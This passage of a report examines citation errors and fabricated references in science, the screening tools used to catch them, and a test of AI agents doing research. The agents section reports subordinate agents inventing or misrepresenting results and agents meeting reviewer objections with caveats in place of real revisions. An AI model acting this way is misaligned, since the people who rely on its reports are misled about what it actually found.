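Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled 46 studies of medical articles in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025). They found that 16.9% of citations did not accurately reflect the cited work, and that 8.0% of all citations contained major errors. The error rate had not clearly improved over time.

In Jeong's test, which offers the nearest figures for models, 11% to 16% of citations to real biomedical works did not support their claims. That is somewhat worse than the 8.0%, but the comparison is loose because one study relied on human readers and the other on language models. Models have added many references to works that do not exist, which were rare in print before. Unsupported citations were already common, and peer review had never filtered them out.

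Bianchi and colleagues used their GPT-5 checker to look for other kinds of error in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. They limited it to mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Human experts examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

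These figures allow a rough correction. If 83.2% of the flagged mistakes are genuine and the checker finds 60% of what is there, the average paper contains

$$\frac{4.66\times0.832}{0.60}\approx6.5$$

mistakes. This assumes that the checker finds natural mistakes as easily as planted ones, which nobody has tested. Most are minor. But the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue.

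Many of these mistakes predate chatbots. Papers from the 2018 ICLR conference averaged 4.1 flagged mistakes each. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true number was about 0.3 million. The ICLR average had reached 5.2 by 2025, and the NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices explain only part of the NeurIPS rise, because the number of flagged mistakes also grew in the first ten pages. AI-assisted writing and rushed work in a fast-growing field could both be reasons, but the study does not separate their effects.

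Human checkers also make mistakes, which complicates using them as the standard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a check of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human audit.

### Studies run by agents

A paper with no invented references or wrong numbers can still fail as research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking scientists who had written those papers to grade the results. They chose this method because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one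 that a conference accepts.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect, from inside a model that makes predictions from tables, when new data no longer resemble the old. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 to spend on model use, and rented processors for experiments. The scientists rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled facts and engineering fairly well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most technical faults without help. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which was told to double-check such work, caught all five before the final draft.

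The serious errors were in the reasoning and the choice of evidence. In the second study, the agent tried six statistics as warning signals, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called that step "a huge leap". The agents also tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on promising ideas too early.

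AI reviewers had pointed out many of these weaknesses. The agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims without changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues note that they required a paper and offered no option to abstain, which may have encouraged the negative result. It is unclear whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work, since they never saw a paper that deserved acceptance.

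Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that rapid, self-accelerating AI progress is near. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question failed in many of the same ways, so the result does not depend on one model. Developers have released stronger models since then, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

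### Screening references

Publishers can automate the citation checks that reviewers skip. Fortune (2026) reports that the ICLR conference has hired GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, to look for fabricated citations during peer review. Topaz and colleagues want every journal to verify references before reviewers see a paper.

Automatic checks produce many false alarms, however. Sakai and colleagues matched titles against databases, then examined the flagged references by hand. Their results show what would happen if a conference acted only on papers with a minimum number of flags:

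| Flagged references in a paper | Papers | Flagged papers with a confirmed fake | Share of all confirmed papers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 or more | 694 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 57% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% | 20% |

A conference that rejected every flagged paper would wrongly reject nine papers for each one with a fake reference. If it acted only on papers with four flags, it would miss 80% of the fakes that Sakai and colleagues confirmed. Someone therefore has to check the flagged references, which is far less work than checking every reference. The tool that Bienz and colleagues used leaves about five to ten references per paper to check by hand. They suggest that authors supply an identifier or a copy of any hard-to-find work, which would put the burden on those who cite it.

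Publishers disagree about how to respond to AI-related errors. Retraction Watch reports that Taylor & Francis sends a paper back to its authors when references are suspect, and usually rejects it if the problem affects more than a small proportion of citations. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. The Decoder reports that arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors.

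Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz favours retraction only when the fabricated references are central to the conclusions, and a correction otherwise. In the Lancet audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references were apparently fabricated. For now the dispute is mostly theoretical, since publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by February 2026.

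A database lookup does not catch unsupported citations. Hosseini calls inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations the "bigger and more important problem".

### Invented works in citation databases

Even looking up a cited title may become less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports a steep rise since 2024 in such entries that match no real publication. An author who searches for a suspicious title may therefore find it listed and conclude that it is genuine.

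Audits can also miss an invented reference once enough authors have copied it. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues treated a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title, and a copied invention can meet that standard. Language models may learn the invented reference too, because their training text includes many of the same open-access papers.

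Better models would produce fewer new fake references, but the existing ones stay in print until somebody removes them. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". Even if many papers have cited an invented title, a check would expose it by requiring the work itself or a record from the journal said to have published it.
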